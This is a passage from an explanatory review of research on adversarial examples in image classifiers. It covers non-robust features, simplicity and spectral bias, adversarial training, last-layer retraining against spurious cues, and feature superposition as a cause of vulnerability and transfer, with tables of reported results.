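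Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations of this kind. He trained one target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10. Each step of the attack then lowered the sum

loss of the target network for the wrong class + average loss of the ten others for the correct class

The result fools the target network, but the ten others still answer correctly. Nakkiran tested whether these perturbations also fooled a newly trained network, then repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave clean images the correct label or the shifted one.

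| Perturbations | Fool a fresh network | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Built not to transfer, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring perturbations fooled the network they targeted about 99% of the time, but the new network learned nothing useful about the target classes from them. It learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels instead. Adversarial examples can therefore also come from flaws in a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the same result strengthens the explanation of transfer, because the new network could no longer learn the target classes from the perturbations once they stopped transferring.

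In the rows for ordinary perturbations, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the L-infinity perturbations. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on the kind and size of the attack.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. His images were all black or all white, on a scale from −1 to 1, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an adversary changes every pixel by up to 0.9. But an 18-layer residual network, trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so it became fragile while fitting the wrong labels. This is the kind of overfitting that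 Tanay and Griffin described.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. They had claimed that fixing the flaws in a network would not eliminate adversarial examples as long as the network also relied on non-robust features. Nakkiran's experiments are consistent with that claim but rule out the stronger one that the paper's title suggests.

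### Learning without labels

Li and colleagues questioned whether a feature should be called useful if it only helps predict labels. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets without labels, using contrastive learning (the method behind SimCLR), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden patches) and a diffusion model (which removes noise added to an image). They fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

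On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the robust dataset kept 88% of the accuracy with labelled training, 78% with contrastive learning and 86% with a diffusion model. The non-robust dataset kept 65%, 7% and 14%. On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset kept at least 79% with every method, while the non-robust dataset kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features of the images.

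The low scores have another possible explanation. The images in the non-robust dataset still show whole objects, which are unrelated to the labels. A network that has to fill in missing patches can reduce its loss a lot by representing the visible object, but very little by representing a pattern too faint to see. The linear classifier then has to find the faint pattern in a representation that may have discarded it. The result therefore shows that non-robust features summarize an image poorly, but they may still predict its label, which is all the original definition requires.

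Li and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same design. This fits the shared-features explanation if the features a network learns depend on its task as well as its data. The separation is incomplete, since accuracy on the labelling task fell from 78.5% to 33.2% when they simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed an image's representation away from the original.

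### Features and blind spots in ordinary attacks

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can find perturbations without useful features by searching for them. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks find them without trying. For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their output probabilities. They then calculated

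D(original, perturbed) / average D(clean image of the original class, clean image of the target class)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the four other networks' answers about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the target class would. A value near 0 means that their answers hardly changed, so the attack exploited a weakness specific to one network.

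The table shows the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10 for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
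| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Very small attacks on an ordinary network mostly used blind spots, while larger ones almost always changed features that the other networks shared. Blind spots still exist at larger budgets, since Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring perturbation for 98.6% of images at 8/255. But an ordinary attack keeps raising the network's confidence in the target class until its steps run out, and with a larger budget it apparently does this by adding features of that class.

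Small alterations to the image also affect the two kinds of perturbation differently. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated, mirrored and recoloured the attacked images. The network still gave the attacker's label for 95.1% of images with ordinary perturbations, but for only 3.9% of those with perturbations built not to transfer. It gave the correct label again for 85.7% of the second group.

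Sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the share of blind spots but left shared features as easy to change as before. The average L2 change needed was 0.38 with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, and 1.61 with adversarial training. The two weaknesses therefore respond to different remedies. This is better evidence that they are distinct than the 0.10 threshold is. Crawford and colleagues, however, expect a continuous range between them.

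Their measure depends on the assumption that a pattern shared by several networks comes from the data. Networks of the same design might also share a weakness for other reasons. Under the superposition account, for example, their feature directions might overlap in similar ways. The measure would count such a weakness as a feature of the data.

### Whether the patterns mean anything to people

Ilyas and colleagues described non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but they didn't test people. Studies have disagreed about whether people can make sense of adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could anticipate the labels networks gave to a wide range of them, including digits and images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement between people and networks, which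 fell almost to chance with a different choice of images and answer options. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Many of the images in these studies were obviously altered, unlike the panda.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested fainter perturbations. They computed each perturbation against several networks at once, with a filter that imitates the blur of the human retina. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each image briefly and chose between its true class and the attacker's class. As a control, some images had the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks. People made more errors with the real perturbations, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).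 These perturbations were still large, at up to 32 of 255 steps per colour value, and may have caused errors just by hiding important parts of the object.

Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, avoided this problem. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, each version had a perturbation aimed at a different wrong class. A person might have to choose which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat.

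People chose the version the networks favoured, though only slightly more often than chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the bias were 3 to 5 points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for each class tested. General damage to the image can't explain a preference between two perturbations with different targets, so at least some of the patterns that mislead networks have a related meaning for people.

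The effect on people is very small, whereas the same kind of perturbation can completely reverse a network's answers. Veerabadran and colleagues also forced people to choose between images with the same visible object, so that only the perturbation could guide the answer. In ordinary viewing, the object would dominate. Attacking several networks together also favours patterns that the networks share, so the results are weak evidence about the blind spots of a single network. Non-robust features are not all incomprehensible to people, but people give them far less weight than networks do.

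### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training makes non-robust features unreliable, so the network has to depend on other features. Crawford and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using an attack that took 100 gradient steps to push each image towards a chosen wrong class.

| Training | Unaltered | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
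| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

The improvement under attack is very large, but the error rate on unaltered images doubles, from 5.9% to 12.2%. Even the robust network misclassifies more than a third of the images at 8/255, a change that leaves the object easy to recognise. Its 61.6% accuracy is probably optimistic, since an attack that could aim for any wrong class would have more ways to succeed. The figure also comes from a single network and is not a record for the benchmark.

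Adversarial training also made shared features harder to change. The average L-infinity change needed rose from 0.013 to 0.051 on CIFAR-10 but only about doubled on SVHN, from 0.021 to 0.045, so the benefit varies between image collections.

The model with two bell-shaped classes suggests why accuracy falls. For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial training makes the classifier treat a pattern of variance σ² as if its variance were

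σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4)

where c grows with the budget. With c = 0.01, the weight of the strong pattern in the earlier example falls only from 1 to 0.98, while that of the faint pattern falls from 10 to about 3.8. An adversary gains less by changing the faint pattern, but the classifier also makes less use of good evidence when there is no adversary.

For some kinds of data, a classifier can be made robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem with one robust and one non-robust feature, in which the robust feature alone separates the classes perfectly. Ordinary training still uses both features and produces a fragile classifier, whereas adversarial training produces one that is fully accurate and fully robust. In CIFAR-10, the lower accuracy after adversarial training suggests that the robust features these networks learn do not yet fully make up for the non-robust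 features they stop using.

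## Digits stacked on photographs: why the easiest cue is learned

Training images usually contain several cues that predict the label, and a network can reach a low loss without using all of them. In an ordinary photograph the cues overlap, so it is hard to measure how much the network relies on each one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by joining two pictures, each of which predicted the label.

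In the stacked images, an MNIST digit sits above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. The digit is the easier cue, because a linear classifier can tell 0s from 1s. The photographs are harder to classify but still informative, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on them without the digits.

### Scrambling each half

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 stacked images, and all four classified nearly every unaltered test image correctly. They then scrambled one half at a time, replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen image and keeping the label. The scrambled half still looks normal but no longer predicts the label, and in about half of the images it contradicts the other half.

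These results are AUC values (the area under a precision-recall curve) instead of accuracy. AUC measures how well a network's scores separate the two classes. Here, 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

| Network | Unaltered | Photographs scrambled | Digits scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
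| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Scrambling the photographs barely changed even the networks' scores, so a 0 above a truck got the same confident answer as a 0 above a car. Scrambling the digits reduced performance to about chance, even though the photographs were intact. Two other combinations of digits and objects gave the same result.

This reliance on the digit is stronger than the preference for texture in the conflict images. When a digit was present, the networks gave the photographs almost no weight. Otherwise, contradictory photographs should have lowered the networks' confidence.

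The digit always matched the label in the training data, so relying on it was not a mistake by that standard. The stacked images also don't fully show whether a network relies on the digit because it is easier to learn or because it is more reliable, since the digits predict the label slightly better than the photographs do.

To separate the two, Shah and colleagues built artificial inputs, each a list of numbers. A linear cue is a number that is positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. A slab cue is a number whose range is divided into bands that alternate between the two classes, so seven bands require six thresholds. They defined a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it.

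In one dataset, each input had a noisy linear cue that could predict at most 95% of the labels and 49 seven-band cues that could each predict all of them. Each of six small networks was trained with 180 combinations of settings. The best versions scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and fell to about 50% when the linear cue was scrambled. Networks with the same designs reached about 100% when the data contained only band cues. The easy linear cue therefore lowered their accuracy by about five points, even without an attack or distribution shift.

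Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the surface regularities in real data are simple in this sense, but this is harder to establish for photographs. Texture, which seems an obvious candidate, may not be simpler than shape, since Hermann and colleagues found that convolutional networks learned shape at least as readily when only shape predicted the label.

### Fewer cues and a smaller margin

Suppose an input contains 100 independent cues, and each has to change by 1 before it points to the other class. If a classifier takes a majority vote of the cues, an attacker has to change 50 of them to produce a tie, which requires a perturbation with an L2 norm of √50, or about 7.1. If the classifier uses only one cue, a change of 1 is enough. The margin grows with the square root of the number of cues the classifier uses.

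This advantage depends on the norm. Under an L-infinity limit of 1, the attacker can change all 100 cues at once, so the vote is no safer than the single cue.

Shah and colleagues tested the argument with universal perturbations, each of which misleads a network on many different inputs. For DenseNet-121, 99.3% of the L2 perturbation fell on the pixels of the digit. On the artificial data, three different kinds of network had nearly the same universal perturbation, as expected if transfer comes from shared cues.

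They also tested two common remedies. One was an ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks. They tested ensembles only on artificial data. When all the cues were equally difficult, different networks learned different cues, and combining five networks improved accuracy by roughly 15%, and ten by roughly 20%. When one cue was easy but noisy, every network learned it and made the same errors, so accuracy stayed at 75% even with ten networks.

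Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on inputs with ten five-band cues and ten harder seven-band cues. A classifier using all twenty could reach an L2 margin of 0.62, but one using only the easier ten could reach at most 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand perturbations of up to 0.25 but did not use the harder cues. When trained against perturbations of 0.30 or more, they still did not use them, and their accuracy fell to 50%. Shah and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation, since the networks were large enough to represent the better solution.

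Adversarial training on the stacked images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues state that the networks still ignored the photographs, but their table gives an accuracy of about 50% with scrambled photographs, which would mean that the networks had come to depend on them. The table appears to contain an error, and its figures would fit the text if the column referred to scrambled digits.

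If that reading is correct, a network can use only the digit and still be very robust. Reliance on this easy cue therefore doesn't fully explain why the ordinary networks were so fragile, and how they recognized the digit must also have mattered.

### How gradient descent favours the easy cue

A small example shows why a network starts learning the easy cue first. Each input has two numbers, a linear cue followed by a three-band cue. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the label +1, and two copies of (−1, 0) have the label −1. Either cue alone predicts the label perfectly, because the first number equals the label and the second is 0 only when the label is −1.

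Take a unit that starts with no weight on either cue, responds equally to all four inputs and counts in favour of the first class. Each input pushes the unit's weights in proportion to the label times the input:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) + (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (4, 0)

All four inputs push the linear cue's weight in the same direction. For the band cue, the pushes from the first two inputs cancel and the other two contribute nothing. Its weight can start to grow only once the unit responds differently to the two outer bands, for example because of its random starting weights.

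By then the linear cue may already have lowered the loss. With the usual loss, the push from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the push shrinks to a fiftieth of its original strength. The band cue is still just as informative, but using it would hardly reduce the loss further.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and data with d numbers per input. Two of the numbers are the cues above, and the rest are noise. After a few large training steps, the weights on the linear cue are about √d times larger than those on the band cue, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the test error is already close to zero. The theorem doesn't cover later training, but in their much longer experiments, the networks still relied more on the linear cue.

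The starting weights can change the outcome. When Shah and colleagues first trained a network on the harder seven-band cues alone and then added a linear one, it used both. When they mixed the weights from that first training with at least an equal share of random ones, the network again relied only on the linear cue.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Evidence for the bias in deep networks still has to come from experiments.

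### Slowly varying functions and coarse images

Spectral bias is the related tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In an experiment in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained to reproduce a sum of waves fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that, for wide, shallow networks, learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long to learn.

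Classifiers follow a similar order. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) traces the boundary between two classes during training and finds that low frequencies appear early and higher ones only later. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same tendency with optimisers other than ordinary gradient descent, such as quasi-Newton methods.

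In this research, frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes, whereas in the filtering experiments it described how quickly brightness changes across an image. The four grey pixels (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) show the difference. A linear classifier with the weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) gives them a score of 0.5. The classifier responds only to the alternating, highest-frequency pattern, but its score varies slowly as a function of the input, because it rises in a straight line as that pattern gets stronger.

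The reverse is also possible. Suppose the label changes back and forth six times as an image gets brighter overall. Average brightness has the lowest image frequency, but a classifier needs a rapidly varying function to use it.

Spectral bias therefore gives no general reason to expect networks to rely on blurred shapes rather than fine detail, and it is compatible with networks using detail that people hardly see. It helps explain why band cues are slow to learn, because the network's output has to rise and fall several times as the cue's value increases. Spectral bias alone doesn't explain why a network never learns such cues. For that to happen, the loss also has to become small before the network learns them.

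The two kinds of frequency are related in practice. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured how quickly the outputs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers vary as the input changes, and found that spectral bias is sensitive to the low image frequencies common in photographs. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class, so a good classifier is not simply one that varies slowly everywhere.

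### When training misses a robust network

Gradient training can also produce fragile networks when the data would allow robust ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved this for data that form k clusters in d dimensions. All examples in a cluster share one label, and each cluster's centre lies at distance √d from the origin. The examples scatter around the centre with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each dimension.

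The clusters must also point in nearly perpendicular directions, and there can't be too many of them. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the exact condition is

k · (p + 4σ√d · ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d · ln d + 1) / 10

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of any width, whose units replace negative values with zero. Training moves the weights in infinitely small steps, uses at least k · (ln d)² examples and reaches a small loss. The network then classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But a perturbation with an L2 norm of order

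√(d / (c²k))

changes almost all of its answers, where c is the share of clusters with the rarer label. A robust network for the same data also exists, and changing its answers takes a perturbation larger than √d/8.

The difference is easiest to see without scatter. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, with perpendicular centres and 50 clusters per label. Each centre is 100 from the origin. A simple linear classifier has the weights

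w = (1/d) · Σ yⱼμⱼ

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label, +1 or −1. At the centre of a positive cluster its score is 1, because the other 99 centres are perpendicular and add nothing. The length of w is √(k/d) = 0.1, so a perturbation of length 1/0.1 = 10 brings the score to zero.

This perturbation moves the input 1 unit along each of the 100 cluster directions, away from the positive centres and towards the negative ones. Each move lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 1.

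The robust network has one unit per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and an added constant of −2. At the centre of its own cluster, a unit's activation is 4 − 2 = 2. Every other unit has a sum of −2, so its activation is zero. The perturbation that defeated the linear classifier lowers the active unit from 2 to 1.96 and doesn't activate any other. An attacker needs a perturbation of length 50 to bring this network's score to zero.

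Frei and colleagues use a similar comparison as intuition and prove that trained networks, though not linear, are also sensitive to all k directions at once. Their proof relies on an earlier result about where training leads. Once the loss is low enough, the weights θ approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to

minimise ½‖θ‖², with y · N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

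where N(x) is the network's output. This maximises a margin relative to the size of the weights, which is different from the distance between an input and the boundary. In the example, two units are enough to imitate the linear classifier, one for each label, and ½‖θ‖² can be as low as 0.14. The robust network needs about 100, mainly because of the constants that keep its other units inactive. Small weights therefore favour the fragile solution here, although the conditions do not guarantee the smallest possible weights.

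The same perturbation, with its sign set by the label, works for nearly every input and for every network that training can approach, so universal perturbations and transfer both follow from the theorem. The result holds for any width, so adding units doesn't help. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust, so the data don't make the vulnerability unavoidable.

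Whether a network should use more cues depends on whether the input contains them. With the stacked images, using more cues increased the margin because every input contained both, so each could add evidence. Here, an input contains the direction of only one cluster, so sensitivity to the other 99 only adds ways to attack the network.

The conclusion weakens when there are few clusters. If k stays fixed while d grows, √(d/k) and √d grow at the same rate, and the theorem no longer separates the trained network from the robust one. The conclusion also weakens when almost all clusters share a label, because c is then small. The theorem's assumptions make the classes linearly separable, which is not true of most photograph collections. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, but they leave open whether it holds for other kinds of data and networks.

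### Cues that a network represents but hardly uses

As Hermann and colleagues found with shape, a network can represent a cue that has little influence on its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cues in stacked images of their own. Each image had a 0 or a 1 in the upper half and another digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress), or a vehicle (car or truck) in the lower half.

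When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, a 20-layer residual network relied on that digit completely. Its accuracy was 0% on the worst group of test images, in which the digit and the photograph below it indicated different labels. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on the activations of its last convolutional layer, using images in which the upper digit no longer predicted the label.

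The new classifier recovered the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy. It recovered cars and trucks with high accuracy only if the upper digit had matched the label in 99% or 95% of the original training images, rather than in all of them. Its accuracy was then close to that of a network trained on the lower half alone. In the exact arrangement that Shah and colleagues used, the network still represented some information about the photographs, but there is no evidence that it had learned them well.

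Kirichenko and colleagues turned this test into a remedy. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small set in which the misleading cue is unrelated to the label. They tried it on four tasks:

- **Waterbirds:** tell waterbirds from landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images have the "wrong" background.
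- **CelebA:** recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Blond men make up 1% of the data.
- **MultiNLI:** judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" are common in the contradictions.
- **CivilComments:** recognise toxic comments, some of which mention a religion or another social group.

The table shows accuracy before and after the last layer was replaced. The worst group is whichever combination of label and misleading cue has the lowest accuracy.

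| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue usually gives the right answer. As with HEX, someone has to know in advance which cue is misleading, and here they must also collect examples that break its link with the label. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later method that does not need a balanced set because it gives more weight to withheld examples on which the network has a high loss.

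A test on birds also shows that a background can determine a network's answer even when the network represents the bird well. When every training image had the matching background, accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. The same network scored 94.0% in its worst group when the birds appeared on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had good features for birds before they saw the misleading backgrounds. The networks for the stacked images were not pretrained, so they are better evidence that ordinary training learns the harder cue.

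All these tests involve distribution shift. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test the retrained networks against adversarial perturbations, and a new last layer may be as easy to mislead as the old one if the features below it are fragile.

Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained a new last layer on stylised photographs. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on stylised photographs, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Some of the texture preference therefore comes from the last layer's weights, but most of the difference between these two networks lies in their features.

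## More features than dimensions: interference inside a network

The space in which a network stores its features is often tight. ResNet-18, for example, computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 activations.

### Reading one feature among others

Suppose a layer represents each feature i by a feature direction vᵢ of length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength in the current input. The layer's activations are then the sum

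h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The claim that every concept has a direction of this kind is an assumption about trained networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes exceptions in some models.

A later layer can read feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ. If all the directions are at right angles, each product vⱼ · vᵢ is zero and the reading is exact. But m dimensions have room for at most m directions at right angles, so if a layer stores more than m features, some directions must overlap. This is called superposition. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can recover each feature to a chosen accuracy, since otherwise the layer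 has lost the information.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things isn't proof of superposition. If a two-unit layer represents two features along its axes, rotating both directions together by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

Superposition is useful because most features are absent from most inputs. Two features can share one dimension if the layer stores their difference, a₁ − a₂, so that a positive value represents the first and a negative value the second. Suppose each feature is 1 in 10% of inputs and 0 in the rest, independently of the other. They cancel out only when both are present, which happens in 1% of inputs. A layer that stored only the first feature would miss the second in 10% of inputs.

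The overlap that geometry forces on a layer can be small. For d directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

The minimum overlap is 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, but only 0.03 for ResNet-18's 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions. Training may produce larger overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis explain that an attacker can add up many small overlaps between features. Suppose an absent feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If a perturbation activates all 50 by 0.1, each adds 0.01 to the reading of the absent feature, and together they add 0.5. If the contributions had random signs, their total would typically be about 0.07. A network can learn to subtract a constant such as 0.2 from the reading, which removes the random interference but not the attacker's. The noise on the panda adds up in the same way, across pixels instead of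 features.

### Four classes in two dimensions

A classifier with four classes and two dimensions shows how this leads to a wrong answer. Each input has four numbers, x₁ to x₄, which give the evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest number. The network stores classes 1 and 2 at right angles, class 3 opposite class 1, and class 4 opposite class 2. Its two activations are x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, so the four scores are

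x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂

The table shows an input before and after a perturbation of 0.03 per number.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Scores, two dimensions | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Perturbed input | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Scores, two dimensions | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |
| Scores, four dimensions | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

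Class 1 still has the most evidence in the perturbed input, but the two-dimensional network outputs class 2. The perturbation reduces the real lead of class 1 over class 2 by 0.06, from 0.10 to 0.04. It reduces the lead in the scores by 0.12, because the scores are also affected by the changes to x₃ and x₄, which have nothing to do with whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence.

With four separate dimensions, each score equals its input number, so the network answers correctly. An attacker would have to raise x₂ above x₁ to make it answer class 2, which would also make class 2 the right answer.

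Random noise would rarely reveal this weakness. If each number rises or falls by 0.03, only one of the 16 possible combinations of signs changes the answer, the one in the table. The network can also err without an attack. For the input (0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0), it wrongly gives class 2 a higher score (0.50) than class 1 (0.30). Such errors are uncommon when most inputs are mostly zeros.

All four numbers are reliable evidence for their classes, and the training data need not contain any misleading pattern. The error comes entirely from how the network stores the numbers, so replacing surface regularities with better cues would not prevent it.

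### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied larger versions of this task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each class had its own group of input numbers, most of them zero, and the network had to name the class whose numbers had the largest sum. It first compressed the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then used the compressed input to compute the class scores. The networks were more than 95% accurate. The researchers could find the correct class after each attack by recomputing the sums, and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

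The best perturbation follows from the directions. Let vᵢ be the direction along which input number i moves the activations, and let w_s and w_t be the directions that give the scores of the correct class s and the wrong class t. A perturbation δ changes the lead of t over s by

Σ δᵢ · vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

For a fixed L2 norm, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s). In the four-class example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1), and its inner products with the four class directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The perturbation in the table has the same signs.

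Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare this prediction with attacks found by repeated gradient steps. Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For the largest network, two attacks that used only the network's outputs also resembled the prediction, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55.

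The close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. The formula gives the gradient of the lead in any linear network, so a gradient attack should find roughly this direction whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. The next table shows how often networks with two or five dimensions answered correctly under attack, for perturbations of up to 0.2.

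| | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Within each row, the number of classes rises along with the crowding, so the task also gets harder. But difficulty can't explain all the differences in score, because the network with 10 classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, while the one with only eight classes in two dimensions scored 11.1%.

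In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's input numbers, as the formula predicts.

### Why a perturbation transfers

The formula depends only on the inner products between directions. Rotating all the directions together changes every activation but leaves these products the same, so two networks with rotated copies of one arrangement have the same best perturbations. Perturbations may therefore transfer between networks because of how the networks store features.

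A second network for the four-class task might store class 1 opposite class 4, and class 2 opposite class 3. It would give the perturbed input scores of 0.57 − 0.07 = 0.50 for class 1 and 0.53 − 0.13 = 0.40 for class 2, the same as for the original input. The attack on the first network therefore has no effect on the second.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which classes tended to appear together in an input. Under each condition, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and compared all 45 pairs of networks. When the input numbers were independent, the networks arranged their classes in different ways and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often appeared together, 98% transferred, because this structure led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

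For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' tables of overlaps was 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92 in the three conditions. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the convergence to training, which tends to place features that often occur together where they interfere little with each other.

Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by the non-robust features that networks learn in common. In the synthetic task, all the networks learned to use the same evidence for the same classes, yet the transfer rate ranged from 5% to 98%. Sharing features was not enough for transfer here; the networks also had to store them in similar arrangements. Both explanations trace transfer back to the data, which determine which features are worth learning in the first explanation and how networks arrange them in the second.

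### Class directions in image classifiers

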